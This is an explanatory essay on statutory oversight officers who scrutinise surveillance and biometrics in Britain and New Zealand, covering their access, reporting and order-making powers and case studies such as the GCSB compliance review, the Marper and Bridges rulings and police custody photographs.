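# Statutory oversight officers and the powers needed to scrutinize AI use

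## What a statutory oversight officer is and how to compare one with another

A statutory oversight officer is a person, or a small body of people, who holds office under an Act of parliament and checks how others use powers or technologies that the Act specifies. These powers are mostly intrusive, such as tapping telephones, running informers, keeping DNA profiles or matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. The *overseen body* is the organisation that uses them, such as a police force, an intelligence agency, a government department or sometimes a company. *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2023), from the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), lists specialised overseers of intelligence services in 18 of the 27 member states. Overseers' titles vary (commissioner, inspector, ombudsman, review committee), and so do their own powers, which range from writing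 an annual report to halting an operation under way.

*Democratic and effective oversight of national security services* (Wills, 2015), a paper for the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, uses "oversight" for scrutiny of an activity before, during or after it takes place. It uses "control" only where a body has a direct say in whether or how the activity goes ahead. All oversight officers scrutinise activities, and some also have control over them in this sense.

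### How the office differs from its neighbours

A court decides the cases brought to it on evidence the parties supply, so it is badly placed when a party misleads it. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) described serious and systemic failures at MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, in a case where the High Court and a specialist tribunal had received false evidence. (IPCO is the office of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees covert surveillance by some 600 British public authorities.) Many oversight officers can act without waiting for a case by opening an *own-motion inquiry*, an investigation that requires no complaint or request from a minister. The 2017 edition of FRA's *Surveillance by intelligence services* found that overseers could start checks on their own initiative in all five EU member states with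 detailed laws on the general surveillance of communications.

Unlike the officer, members of parliamentary committees are elected and vote on the budget, and Wills considers these committees best placed to question ministers. But their members have many other duties, often serve short terms, seldom know the technology, and belong to parties that stand to gain or lose from what they find. Expert bodies work full time or nearly so. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which is made up of parliamentarians, complained that its resources and remit had long been inadequate (ISC 2025).

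An ombudsman handles complaints about public administration in general. In many countries ombudsmen are allowed to investigate the security services, but according to Wills they rarely do. Finland's Intelligence Ombudsman, despite the title, is a specialist who has investigative powers and can stop surveillance, and so counts as an oversight officer here. An internal auditor works for the overseen body and reports to its managers. Being inside the body helps the auditor catch mistakes early, and FRA treats sound internal control as a precondition for effective external oversight, but Wills insists that internal inspectors cannot replace external ones.

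A market regulator deals with firms and their customers, covering prices, licences and the safety of what firms sell. Unlike someone walking past a police camera, a customer at least sees the bill and may be able to go elsewhere. The roles of market regulator and oversight officer can overlap. Webster (2026), writing as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, wants a single regime for the police and for shops that use facial recognition to catch thieves. An office that inspected AI developers would likewise be part market regulator and part oversight officer.

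### Why outsiders cannot judge for themselves

The overseen body writes and stores the records and knows which ones matter. Much of the material is secret, often for good reason, and the people its actions affect rarely learn enough to complain.

Martin (2026) reported in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* that the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ wrongly linked a small number of innocent people to terrorism because its method for discovering new suspects failed on one unusual internet application. The consequences included five stops at ports or airports, in which officers detained people, copied their devices and took their biometrics. A traveller in that position knows about the stop but has no way of knowing that a software quirk led to it, and in IPCO's view GCHQ itself could not have foreseen the problem.

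People who do complain about surveillance run into secrecy again, which undermines their right to a fair hearing. FRA found in 2023 that little had changed on this point in six years. AI makes the problem worse. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, concluded that intelligence agencies do their advanced data processing almost entirely in secret. It also pointed to British agencies' exemptions from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. Where such exemptions shut out the ordinary regulators, the oversight officer may be the only outsider with a right to examine what the agencies do.

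### Approval, review and orders

*Prior approval* is a rule that an intrusive act may not begin or continue until an independent person agrees to it, as when a householder needs a permit before knocking down a wall. *After-the-fact review* is inspection of what an overseen body has already done, as when a tax inspector checks a shop's books from last year. A *binding order* is a decision that the overseen body must obey unless a court overturns it, such as a food inspector's order to close a dirty kitchen.

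Prior approval can prevent harm, but the approver is judging a plan, mostly from the applicant's own account. Inspection examines what actually happened, but too late for the person affected. An office may therefore want both powers. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes errors that even careful prior approval could not have caught. After one such error came to light, MI5 reviewed its files and found ten more cases in which covert cameras had kept taking pictures after permission ran out or staff had been slow to cancel the permission.

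Wills wants another body to review the approver's decisions, but notes that this is awkward when the approver is a judge, because the reviewer then second-guesses a court. A specialist commission with judicial expertise but without the status of a court avoids this problem. Wills also favours a security-cleared advocate who argues for the absent target, so that approval does not become automatic.

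### Eight questions for comparing offices

1. Whose conduct does the office cover, and does that include private suppliers? Webster points out that the police own and run very few of the cameras whose footage they use. Local councils operate many, and shops and household doorbells supply more. A law confined to the police would regulate one user of the technology tightly and leave the others alone. Suppliers can also escape in the small print. Telecommunications operators made 360 of the 1,730 reportable errors that IPCO counted in 2024 in requests for communications data (records of who contacted whom and when, without the content) outside the intelligence agencies. The commissioner may declare an error serious, and so inform the person harmed, only if a public authority made it.

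2. What may the officer see, and who decides what is relevant? An *access right* is a legal right to see documents, systems, premises and staff. A *power to compel* adds a legal consequence for refusing. Wills holds that the overseers must decide what is relevant, never the services, though always within the limits of the office's mandate, which means that a body wishing to withhold a document can still argue that it lies outside the mandate. Material from abroad raises a separate difficulty. Under the principle of originator control, an agency may not pass on what a foreign partner has shared without that partner's consent, and if the rule applies to overseers, a foreign service gets a veto over domestic oversight. The strongest arrangement Wills describes was in use in Norway and the Netherlands, where overseers could search the services' databases directly. At the other end, *Features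 of oversight bodies* quotes a 2016 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights called a Hungarian committee's supervision limited because it did not appear to have detailed access to relevant documents.

3. What must the overseen body report unasked, and how soon? A *duty to report errors* obliges it to tell the officer of its own breaches. The recommendations published with Wills's paper go further and would have services volunteer information about any activity that carries particular risks to human rights. Timing matters as much as scope. When contractors for a British housing department used human sources without authorisation, staff raised concerns in July 2023 about work that had begun the previous October, and the department told the commissioner in late October 2023. IPCO called this swift. A law that fixes the period in days, and specifies whether the clock starts at suspicion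 or at confirmation, leaves less to opinion.

4. Can the officer stop anything? Of the five EU states with detailed laws on general surveillance, FRA found in 2017 that overseers had binding powers of some kind in three. Finland's ombudsman can order surveillance to end, and can even suspend a measure that a court has authorised while the court looks again. The Swedish commission that Wills describes could find that a service had handled someone's data unlawfully, but had to turn to one authority for compensation and another for deletion. The European Court of Human Rights expects more of a body that offers redress: FRA summarised its case law as requiring access to premises and data, binding decisions, and an answer to the complainant.

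5. Who decides what the office publishes and what it must black out? In Britain the prime minister decides, after consulting the commissioner's office, whether the annual report can appear in full. The commissioner sent the report for 2024 on 24 July 2025 and Parliament received it on 16 December. Wills recommends that the law itself require a public version of both periodic and investigation reports.

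6. Who appoints and removes the officer? *Security of tenure* means legal limits on who may remove an officer and for what reasons. Appointment can rest with parliament, with ministers or with both. Austria requires a two-thirds vote in the National Council for the five members of its newest commission, so a government with a bare majority has to find support elsewhere. High hurdles have a price, however. Czechia legislated for an oversight body from 2018 and set so many conditions for membership that, in FRA's 2023 account, it had still not begun work. Empty posts do damage even where an office is long established: Webster reports a considerable backlog of casework from a period without a Biometrics Commissioner, because the law let nobody else decide the applications.

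7. Who controls money and staff? The British Home Secretary sets the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's budget, and the Home Office is also among the bodies the commissioner oversees. The allocation for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, while demand was rising. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. No minister has to interfere in a single case for that to weaken the office.

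8. Does the office have the technical skill to understand what it sees? A right to enter a database is worth little to someone who cannot query it. FRA found in 2017 that overseers' limited computing expertise, and their limited technical capacity to reach the data in full, posed a major challenge. Croatia's answer was to require a member with a degree in electrical engineering or a related field on its civilian oversight council; IPCO has a panel of outside technologists who join some inspections. AI adds the problem of recognition, since IPCO's criteria for it extend to features inside ordinary off-the-shelf software, which an inspector has to notice before asking about them. Where an office cannot test a system or commission independent tests, Webster warns, the supplier's own assessment tends to fill the gap.

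### How to tell whether an office works

Few governments have looked into this. In 2015, Wills named Belgium and the Netherlands as exceptions; most states had set up their overseers ten or twenty years earlier and had either never revisited the arrangements or done so only after a scandal or an intelligence failure.

The number of faults on record can rise when conduct improves and fall when it worsens, because it equals the number of faults committed multiplied by the share that somebody detects and reports. Suppose an agency commits 100 faults in a year and a fifth of them are detected and reported, so 20 go on record. The next year it commits only 60, but better auditing means that half are detected and reported, so the recorded number rises by half, to 30, even though conduct has improved.

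Something like this may have happened in Britain, where errors reported by the intelligence agencies rose from 222 in 2023 to 333 in 2024. MI5's errors with bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of records about many people, rose from 43 to 113. IPCO attributed that increase to stricter auditing and found that most of the errors were typing mistakes. The National Crime Agency's interception errors also rose, from 18 to 47, but IPCO attributed that increase to poor training and failures to follow guidance as well as the agency's own searches for old mistakes. The figures alone don't distinguish the two increases, and readers outside the system have to trust IPCO's explanations.

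Low figures are just as hard to interpret. The French commission that advises on surveillance requests issues few negative opinions, which it attributes to the services' good understanding of the law. It may be right, but a timid or poorly informed reviewer would produce the same figure. Low figures can also reflect a high threshold for what is counted. IPCO found no "serious" errors in 2024, and EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) put the number for 2025 at four. An error counts as serious only if it caused someone significant harm or prejudice and telling that person is in the public interest, so a good deal of misconduct could fall below the threshold.

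Better evidence comes from faults that the officer found and the overseen body had not reported. British authorities report most of their errors themselves, which is to their credit but reveals little about what inspectors would catch without those reports. Faults that others exposed first are also useful evidence, because they are known misses by the overseer. Wills observes that journalists exposed secret detention and rendition (the covert transfer of suspects between countries) before the standing overseers did.

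Changes in practice count for more than findings. IPCO, for example, found a fault early but did not get it corrected for several years. In 2023 it asked MI5 and GCHQ to review how they kept track of USB sticks, laptops and similar devices, and both were unable to locate a considerable number. Three years later, as Martin reported, GCHQ still could not account for devices "in the thousands", and the commissioner was disappointed at how long its investigation had taken. GCHQ says it has now acted on all the recommendations.

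Evidence that an officer has overcome a refusal is the rarest kind, partly because an officer who never asks for anything unwelcome is never refused. After an inspection in November 2023, the Foreign Office withheld documents from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The Foreign Secretary upheld the decision in July 2024, saying the documents were outside the commissioner's remit. The commissioner then formally requested them under the legal power to compel disclosure, and received them that September. A new Foreign Secretary had taken over in the meantime, so the power to compel may not be the only reason the documents were released.

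## Part-time judges as watchdogs, 1985 to 2013

The British offices that came before the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's were much smaller, and a senior judge, often retired, headed each one. Parliament created the first in the Interception of Communications Act 1985, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Malone v United Kingdom* (1984) that English law was not clear enough about when the authorities could tap a telephone. Under the Act, a minister signed each interception warrant, and a commissioner, who had to be a serving or former senior judge, reviewed how ministers used that power. Officials and telephone companies had to give the commissioner any documents or information the job required. The commissioner could not cancel a warrant and could only report to the prime minister, who put a yearly report before Parliament.

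The Police Act 1997 gave judges stronger powers over secret entry and bugging by the police. It set up surveillance commissioners, also senior judges, who could quash an authorisation. In the most sensitive cases, such as planting a microphone in someone's home, the police normally had to wait for a commissioner's approval. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 extended these commissioners' work to other covert surveillance. The Office of Surveillance Commissioners' *Annual Report of the Chief Surveillance Commissioner* for 2013/14 lists interception and the intelligence services as the two areas that stayed outside their remit. For those areas, the 2000 Act provided a tribunal for complaints and two other commissioners, who reviewed warrants after ministers had signed them. MI5, unlike the police, therefore did not need a judge's prior approval to bug a house.

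### What the commissioners could see

The Home Affairs Committee's *Counter-terrorism* (2014), a House of Commons report, gives the fullest account of how one of these judges worked. Sir Mark Waller, the Intelligence Services Commissioner, had declined to give evidence and appeared in March 2014 only after the committee summoned him.

Waller worked 120 to 130 days a year and had one personal assistant. In 2012 the agencies obtained 2,838 warrants and authorisations of the kinds he reviewed. He told the MPs he had examined about 6% of them, and later gave the figure in writing as 8.5%. He said the total for that year was inflated because one agency had cancelled many warrants and taken out new ones under a different system. In 2013 he examined about 200 of some 1,700, or 12%. Sir Anthony May, the Interception of Communications Commissioner, had nine inspectors but could say only that he examined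 5% to 10% of applications, because he did not know how many there were.

Waller visited each agency twice a year, after choosing warrants to review from a full list with short descriptions. For each warrant, he read the submission in which staff argued that the intrusion was necessary and went no further than the intelligence justified, and he questioned the people who had written it. In three years he had found one faulty warrant, which contained a wrong description left over from a template. The agencies also reported errors to him, such as a warrant that someone had forgotten to renew.

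A sample of this size would probably catch widespread abuse but could easily miss a few bad cases. Suppose that five of the 1,700 warrants in 2013 were unlawful, and that the judge would recognise any of them on reading it. A random sample of 200 would include at least one of them a little less than half the time. With ten unlawful warrants, the chance rises to about 70%. Waller could choose warrants concerning a particular country or person, so his odds may have been better than a random sample's, but he could not pick a warrant that was missing from the list. He raised this with the agencies at almost every visit, asking them to assume that he did not believe a word they said. They replied that so many people handle the paperwork that hiding an operation would take a massive conspiracy, and he accepted that.

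Some activities never appeared on the list. Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let ministers give telecommunications companies secret directions in the interests of national security. Waller told the committee that this power was outside his remit and that nobody had statutory oversight of it, although his website described him as overseeing the "broader conduct" of the services. He did check how the agencies followed the government's guidance on prisoners held abroad, at its request. Staff had to ask whether a prisoner faced a serious risk of cruel treatment and, if so, refer the case upwards. Waller checked that they had taken these steps, but not whether they had judged the risk correctly.

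The public learned little of this. The prime minister could, and still can, remove material from the published reports, as Waller (2014) acknowledged in *Report of the Intelligence Services Commissioner*. The complaints tribunal disclosed less each year. Its report for 2010 ran to forty pages, the next was three pages of statistics, and the one after that was two paragraphs on its website. It had upheld ten of 1,468 complaints, none of them against MI5.

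### The case for a judge

Waller was at first sceptical about two visits a year and a small sample. He told the MPs that he changed his mind because staff took such care over their submissions, since each author knew there was a fair chance that a senior judge would read the file. He said "the whole strength of the Commissioner system" was that he did the work himself. He feared that an inspector-general with a large staff would lose this effect and take up time the agencies needed to protect the country. May thought such an office would dilute personal responsibility. Waller did not want more powers either. If he found people acting unlawfully, he would report them to the police, which he had never had to do.

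This is partly true. An official tempted to exaggerate the case for a warrant has good reason to fear a judge's questions, even if the chance of being questioned is only one in eight. But deterrence works only on people who suspect that they are doing wrong. If an agency and its lawyers share a mistaken view of the law, the prospect of review will not deter them, and a judge who samples the files may find them all in good order. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency is an example.

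### New Zealand before the reform

New Zealand created the office of Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security in 1996, and the law required the Inspector-General to be a retired High Court judge. The office oversaw the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), which intercepts communications, and the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS), which deals with threats such as terrorism and espionage. The GCSB's 2003 Act forbade it to take any action to intercept the communications of a citizen or permanent resident.

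In September 2012, while the internet entrepreneur Kim Dotcom was fighting extradition to the United States, GCSB found that it had unlawfully intercepted the communications of Dotcom and an associate, both New Zealand residents. It brought in Rebecca Kitteridge, a senior public servant, to review its compliance with the law.

Kitteridge (2013), in *Review of Compliance at the Government Communications Security Bureau*, found a wider problem. For years GCSB had helped NZSIS, relying on that service's warrants. GCSB believed that the ban did not apply when it acted as another agency's agent, and that metadata, such as the information on a telephone bill, was not a "communication". The Solicitor-General advised that a court might disagree about the warrants, and on review GCSB's view of metadata also looked wrong. Between April 2003 and September 2012, GCSB had helped NZSIS in this way 55 times,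 in cases potentially involving 85 citizens or permanent residents. It had also helped the police once, in a case involving three.

GCSB had clearly intercepted two people's communications unlawfully, and the cases of 88 more were in doubt. According to GCSB, the Inspector-General concluded in May 2013 that there had been no breaches in the 88 cases, but that the law was unclear and Parliament should amend it. In *GCSB not off the hook*, the critic Keith Locke disputed this reading of the law and quoted the finding as the weaker "arguably no breaches". Locke reported that, by the Inspector-General's count, GCSB had directly intercepted the communications of five of the people and, for most of the others, had obtained only records of whom they contacted.

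One former High Court judge had issued the NZSIS warrants jointly with the minister, and another, the Inspector-General, was responsible for reviewing them. Yet for nine years no one noticed the possible conflict with GCSB's Act. In May 2012 the Inspector-General asked the heads of both agencies about it. They had still not settled the question four months later, when the Dotcom interception became public.

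Kitteridge noted that the office already had the powers of a standing commission of inquiry and could open inquiries on its own initiative. But successive inspectors-general had worked alone, with hardly any permanent support. They visited GCSB about four times a year and spoke mostly to one deputy director, who was also the agency's legal adviser. They did not look at databases or watch staff at work, which Kitteridge attributed to a restriction in the Act governing their office. For some years they also mistook a lack of complaints for a sign of good conduct. The Inspector-General serving in 2012 had recognised this about five years earlier and started regular checks, mainly of formal documents.

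GCSB was supposed to report its own breaches every quarter, but the reports came two to eighteen months apart and stopped after May 2011 because the agency's one compliance adviser was too busy to write them. She told Kitteridge that nobody, including the Inspector-General, had ever asked where they were. GCSB also tended to take legal questions to the Inspector-General when it should have gone to the government's lawyers. After telling GCSB what a law meant, the Inspector-General would be badly placed to find later that the agency had broken it.

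### What changed in 2013 and what the larger office found

Kitteridge recommended borrowing from the Australian model, in which the Inspector-General had a staff of twelve and did not have to be a judge. The government set out its plans in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *GCSB and Oversight Legislation* (2013), and most of them went into the New Zealand Parliament's *Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security Amendment Bill* (2013).

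| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who could serve | A retired High Court judge | No such requirement |
| Staff | Almost no permanent support | A deputy and a permanent staff |
| Own-motion inquiries into propriety | Only with the minister's agreement | At the Inspector-General's discretion |
| Inspection | Programme centred on warrants and formal documents | Yearly review of all compliance systems, plus unscheduled audits |
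| Verdict on the agencies | No set form | Yearly statement of how far each agency's compliance systems are sound |
| Publication | Annual reports, hard to find online | Inquiry and annual reports online, minus secret material |
| Minister's reply to inquiry reports | No explicit duty | Compulsory |
| Term | Three years, renewable | Up to three years, renewable once |

The bill kept the subsection that Kitteridge had linked to the inspectors-general not using the databases. The office gained access through practical arrangements instead. GCSB's *Annual Report* for 2013/14 states that the two agencies gave it "appropriate and flexible access to systems, staff and information". Parliament also removed the legal doubt about GCSB helping the police and NZSIS, largely by amending the agency's Act to permit it.

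Cheryl Gwyn, a lawyer who had not been a judge, took over in May 2014. In her first assessment, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security's *Release of Annual Report 2013/14*, she said she could not certify either agency's compliance systems as sound, partly because she was new and her office was still short of resources. She added that the systems were not necessarily unsound. GCSB had made significant progress, but NZSIS had no overall compliance framework during the year and no dedicated compliance or audit staff. The government's 2013 paper had described NZSIS as the agency that put more effort into compliance, and the previous Inspector-General had spent most of their time overseeing it. The old office had evidently checked many NZSIS warrants without raising concerns about how the service as a whole complied with the law.

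More inquiries followed, including one in 2014 into NZSIS's release of information to the blogger Cameron Slater. *Inspector-General publishes report on inquiry into release of NZSIS information* (Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, 2014) records that the service's director, by then Rebecca Kitteridge, accepted every recommendation. Gwyn (2017) reported in *Annual Report* that the office was also examining whether New Zealand's agencies had any part in the CIA's detention and interrogation of prisoners, and how NZSIS obtained data from financial companies without a warrant. A new Act in 2017 ended the minister's formal role in approving the office's work programme.

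The clearest contrast with the sampling judges came in a March 2024 report on three NZSIS warrants, summarised in Transparency International New Zealand's *Spy Watching*. The warrants covered whole classes of people in counter-terrorism work, and the Inspector-General found that the first two did not meet the legal tests of necessity and proportionality. Waller had applied much the same tests to hundreds of warrants and never found one that failed. British agencies may simply have prepared better cases, but the finding shows that New Zealand's overseer was prepared to disagree with an agency about the substance of a warrant as well as its wording.

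New Zealand changed too many things at once for anyone to credit the improvement to one of them. GCSB was also rebuilding its own compliance, and by June 2014 it had carried out 73 of the 76 recommendations Kitteridge had addressed to it. The legal powers changed least, since the old office could already demand documents and open inquiries into unlawful conduct. The old office had lacked staff, time and a duty to look at whole systems.

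### How the Snowden disclosures changed opinion

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish secret documents on mass surveillance that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. New Zealand's reform was already under way, and its plans, published in April, cite the Dotcom case. The disclosures had more effect on the debate about oversight in Britain, where they led the Home Affairs Committee to examine the commissioners. Snowden gave ineffective oversight as one of his reasons for acting.

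Waller was about to publish his report for 2012 when news broke of an allegation that GCHQ was using its American partners to get round British law. He told the MPs that he had been "absolutely terrified" that the agency had been fooling him for eighteen months, and that he went there at once to find out. His published report stated that he had discussed matters fully with senior officials and was satisfied. Under questioning, he agreed that he had seen GCHQ's second-in-command, discussed the matter and accepted the answers. He later wrote to the committee that he had met several senior officials, including a lawyer, and had questioned the head of the agency. He also said that GCHQ had shown him how it worked, and that he knew the parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee would be investigating.

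The MPs called the oversight system ineffective and a product of "a time when a person's word was accepted without question". They wanted full-time commissioners with enough staff to examine at least half of all warrants. David Davis, a Conservative MP who gave evidence to them, thought the commissioners were good people doing impossible jobs. Nick Pickles of the campaign group Big Brother Watch wanted judges to approve interception warrants in advance, as they already did for police bugging. The security minister still called the British system one of the strongest in the world.

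More inspection would have answered only part of the complaint. The committee noted suggestions that parliamentary overseers in Britain and the United States had known about the programmes all along. If so, the problem was that the public did not know what its overseers were accepting as lawful. Waller conceded that members of the public he talked to had not known his office existed. In New Zealand, Gwyn also concluded, in the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security's *Release of Annual Report 2014/15*, that staff who suspect wrongdoing inside an agency need a clear and protected way to report it. Her office wrote a policy for handling such disclosures and, for the first time, published its programme of work.

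Britain merged its commissioners into a single office in 2017. In his final report, Sir Stanley Burnton, the last Interception of Communications Commissioner, asked the prime minister to give the new office proper resources.

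## The biometrics and surveillance camera commissioners, 2012 to 2021

The judges described in the last section reviewed warrants for secret surveillance, but nobody outside the police reviewed the records of fingerprints and DNA that forces openly took from people they arrested. From 2001, police in England and Wales could keep this material indefinitely, even if the person was never convicted. Two people challenged the practice: S, a child acquitted of attempted robbery, and Marper, whose prosecution for harassing his partner had been dropped.

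In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that keeping the applicants' records breached their right to private life. It objected to a "blanket and indiscriminate" power that applied regardless of the person's age or the seriousness of the suspected offence. England, Wales and Northern Ireland appeared to be the only places in the Council of Europe with such a power. Scotland kept the DNA of unconvicted people only if they were adults charged with violent or sexual offences, and normally for three years.

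The government argued that the database solved crimes. It held about 181,000 profiles that the police would have had to destroy under the rules in force before 2001, and 8,251 of these had later been linked to crime scenes, in cases that included 109 murders. The court found the figures impressive but incomplete, because they did not show how many links had led to convictions. In most of the individual cases the government described, the suspect's DNA had matched a stain already on file, which police can establish by checking a new profile once and then destroying it. The court also criticised the lack of independent review of whether the police had good reason to keep a particular person's records.

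### Two offices under one Act

A Labour government legislated in 2010, but the relevant provisions never came into force. The coalition that followed replaced them with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Wiles (2017), the second Biometrics Commissioner, explains in *Annual Report 2016* that under the new rules police may keep DNA profiles and fingerprints indefinitely only if they come from people with a conviction. Shorter periods apply to people charged with serious offences but not convicted, to young people, and to material kept for national security.

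If the police arrest someone for certain serious offences but bring no charge, they need the Biometrics Commissioner's consent, a form of prior approval, to keep the person's biometric material for up to three years.

A chief officer who decides that the police need to keep someone's fingerprints or DNA profile for national security must send the commissioner the decision and the reasons within 28 days. The commissioner can demand further documents, and can order the material destroyed if keeping it is unnecessary and no other law allows the police to keep it. The *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 Explanatory Notes* (2012) state that the police can challenge such an order only by judicial review, in which a court examines whether a decision was lawful.

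The duty to hand over documents to the commissioner and the commissioner's power to order destruction apply only to national security cases, although the Act also requires the commissioner to keep the ordinary use of DNA and fingerprints under review.

The Act's other office, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had three functions: to encourage compliance with a code of practice on surveillance cameras, review how the code was working, and advise on it.

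| | Biometrics Commissioner | Surveillance Camera Commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | DNA and fingerprints | Code of practice on surveillance cameras |
| Right to demand documents | In national security cases | None |
| Prior approval | For keeping material from some people arrested but not charged | None |
| Binding orders | Destruction in national security cases | None |
| Reports due from the police | Each national security decision, within 28 days | None |
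| Who appoints the commissioner and provides staff | Home Secretary | Home Secretary |

The Home Secretary also writes the camera code, which Parliament approves. Certain public bodies must "have regard" to it, so they must take it into account but may depart from it for good reason. The Act mainly lists local councils, police and crime commissioners, and the chief officers of police forces in England and Wales. Shops, hospitals, rail companies and government departments are not on the list, although ministers can add other bodies by an order that both Houses of Parliament approve. Ignoring the code is not in itself an offence or grounds for a lawsuit, but a court may take that failure into account in a case about something else.

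### Custody photographs

Police usually photograph the people they arrest and take their fingerprints and DNA. The *Marper* case was not about photographs, and the part of the Act that responded to it left them out. Photographs therefore fell outside the Biometrics Commissioner's remit, just as software was making it possible to search them by face.

MacGregor (2014), the first commissioner, describes in *Annual Report 2014* how the police started using *retrospective facial recognition*, in which they take a stored image, such as a still from a security camera, and search for the face in a database after the event. In January 2014 he heard that they were considering it and asked them to keep him informed. At a meeting that April, he learned that they had already loaded some 12 million custody photographs onto the Police National Database and that the search tool had gone live five days earlier.

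The High Court had already ruled in 2012 that the police policy of keeping photographs of unconvicted people was unlawful. It gave the police time to write a new policy, which it said should take "months, not years". More than two years later the police apparently still had no new policy, and the database included hundreds of thousands of people who had never been charged with anything. MacGregor also doubted that anyone had tested the software rigorously.

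MacGregor could not order the police to delete photographs. He wrote to the chief constable in charge of the project, who replied that searching photographs was "substantially different" from searching DNA and fingerprints. MacGregor thought that a searchable database of faces was arguably a much greater threat to privacy than one of DNA or fingerprints. He pressed Home Office officials, spoke to other regulators and sent his concerns to a parliamentary inquiry. Andrew Miller, the MP who chaired the inquiry, said in a statement published by UK Parliament that the committee was "alarmed" to find the police using the software "without any regulatory oversight".

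Despite the publicity, the uploads were continuing 18 months after MacGregor first urged the Home Office to act, according to his second report, which UKAuthority covered in *Police national database still holds illegal photos*. Wiles later counted more than 20 million facial images on police databases, as Police Professional reported in *Forces' use of facial images 'gone far beyond original custody purpose'*. In February 2026 Webster, the current commissioner, was still asking for a clear statutory basis for keeping these photographs.

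MacGregor had more success with the material that the Act did cover. He reported that, because of problems with the Police National Computer, which triggers automatic deletion, the police had lost records they should have kept and kept others they should have deleted. The police also could not bypass his consent, since a force that did not apply for it had to give up the material. Few forces other than London's Metropolitan Police applied. The rest may have lost useful evidence, but this did not harm the people they had arrested.

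The office depended heavily on the Home Office. MacGregor started on three days a week and went full-time within a year. He had three staff and a budget of £300,000 for 2014/15, and a Home Office recruitment freeze prevented him from hiring a fourth. His staff worked in the department's headquarters, with no physical barrier to keep other Home Office employees out. The Cabinet Office refused his request for a separate website because, under its rules, the need to appear independent was not a sufficient reason. These arrangements do not show that officials interfered with his decisions, but they are unlikely to have reassured members of the public with complaints about the police.

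### Bridges and live facial recognition

Police were also starting to use *live facial recognition*, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with those on a watchlist. Software measures each face and scores its similarity to the faces on the list. If a score exceeds a set threshold, the software alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to act. South Wales Police used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) estimates that the system may have scanned 500,000 faces, the vast majority belonging to people who were not on any watchlist.

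Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was near the cameras on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March. He sued South Wales Police with the support of Liberty, a campaign group, and lost in 2019. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal unanimously upheld three of his five grounds of appeal.

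The most important problem was that the rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force's watchlists could include "other persons where intelligence is required", which meant anyone of interest to the police. One list used on the shopping street contained 536 people, in effect every suspect in the force's area. No document limited where officers could use the cameras. This discretion also undermined the force's data protection assessment, which had assumed that its use of the system respected the right to private life.

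The other successful ground concerned discrimination. Public bodies in Britain must consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes, and the force had not taken reasonable steps to check the software for bias. A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and saw no sign of bias because 98.5% of the false alerts involved people he classed as "white north European". But he did not know who had walked past without triggering an alert, since the system deleted their data at once. If people he classed differently made up 5% of passers-by, they triggered false alerts less than a third as often as everyone else, but if they made up only 0.5%, they did so about three times as often. The court had seen no clear evidence of bias in the software, but said the force had a duty to make enquiries.

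The judgment did not ban live facial recognition. The court rejected Bridges's argument that the intrusion was disproportionate, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. It also accepted that a police force's own published policies could supply the missing rules, so Parliament did not have to legislate.

The Surveillance Camera Commissioner, Tony Porter, intervened in the appeal, which let him make arguments without being one of the main parties. In the *Surveillance Camera Commissioner annual report 2018 to 2019*, he had already asked for stronger guidance on facial recognition. He had also published his own guidance, but the police had no legal duty to consider it. The court noted that his guidance set no requirements for what police policies should say about who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. These were the two defects on which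 Bridges won. Even with stronger powers, the office might not have identified the problem as precisely as Bridges's lawyers did.

On the day of the *Bridges* judgment, Porter, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, complained in *What next for automated facial recognition* (2020) that the Home Office and the Home Secretary had so far failed to update the surveillance camera code. A revised code came into force in January 2022. It referred to the ruling, but the Home Office said in *Update to surveillance camera code* that the revised code placed no additional burden on users.

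Litigation is an unreliable substitute for an oversight officer. The ruling came more than three years after the first deployment, and Bridges could bring the case only because the police used the cameras openly. Someone whose custody photograph comes up in a database search will probably never find out. Even a successful case may not change what the police do, as their response to the 2012 ruling on custody photographs shows. Courts do not normally check afterwards whether a public body has changed its practices.

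### The Forensic Science Regulator

The Forensic Science Regulator sets standards for laboratories and others who analyse evidence for criminal cases. For more than a decade after the post was created, its holders had no statutory powers, so they could publish standards and set deadlines but not enforce them. Commercial laboratories had a financial reason to comply, because police contracts generally required accreditation, a check of their competence by an outside body. Police forces' own units were under less pressure, and many missed the October 2017 deadline for accreditation in digital forensics, which covers work such as extracting data from phones.

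The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 gave the regulator the power to investigate work that could seriously damage a criminal investigation or a trial, and to demand documents during its inquiries. The regulator can then issue a *compliance notice*, which orders the person responsible to fix the problem and can forbid the work until they do. The recipient can appeal to a tribunal, and the regulator can ask the High Court to enforce the notice.

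The Act also provides for a code of practice, which took effect in October 2023. As with the camera code, a breach is not in itself an offence, but courts can take it into account. Unlike the camera commissioner, the Forensic Science Regulator can investigate and issue an order. Experts whose work falls under the code must now declare whether they complied with it, so lawyers can raise any failure in court. This makes poor compliance easier to see, but police units still need money and staff to meet the standards.

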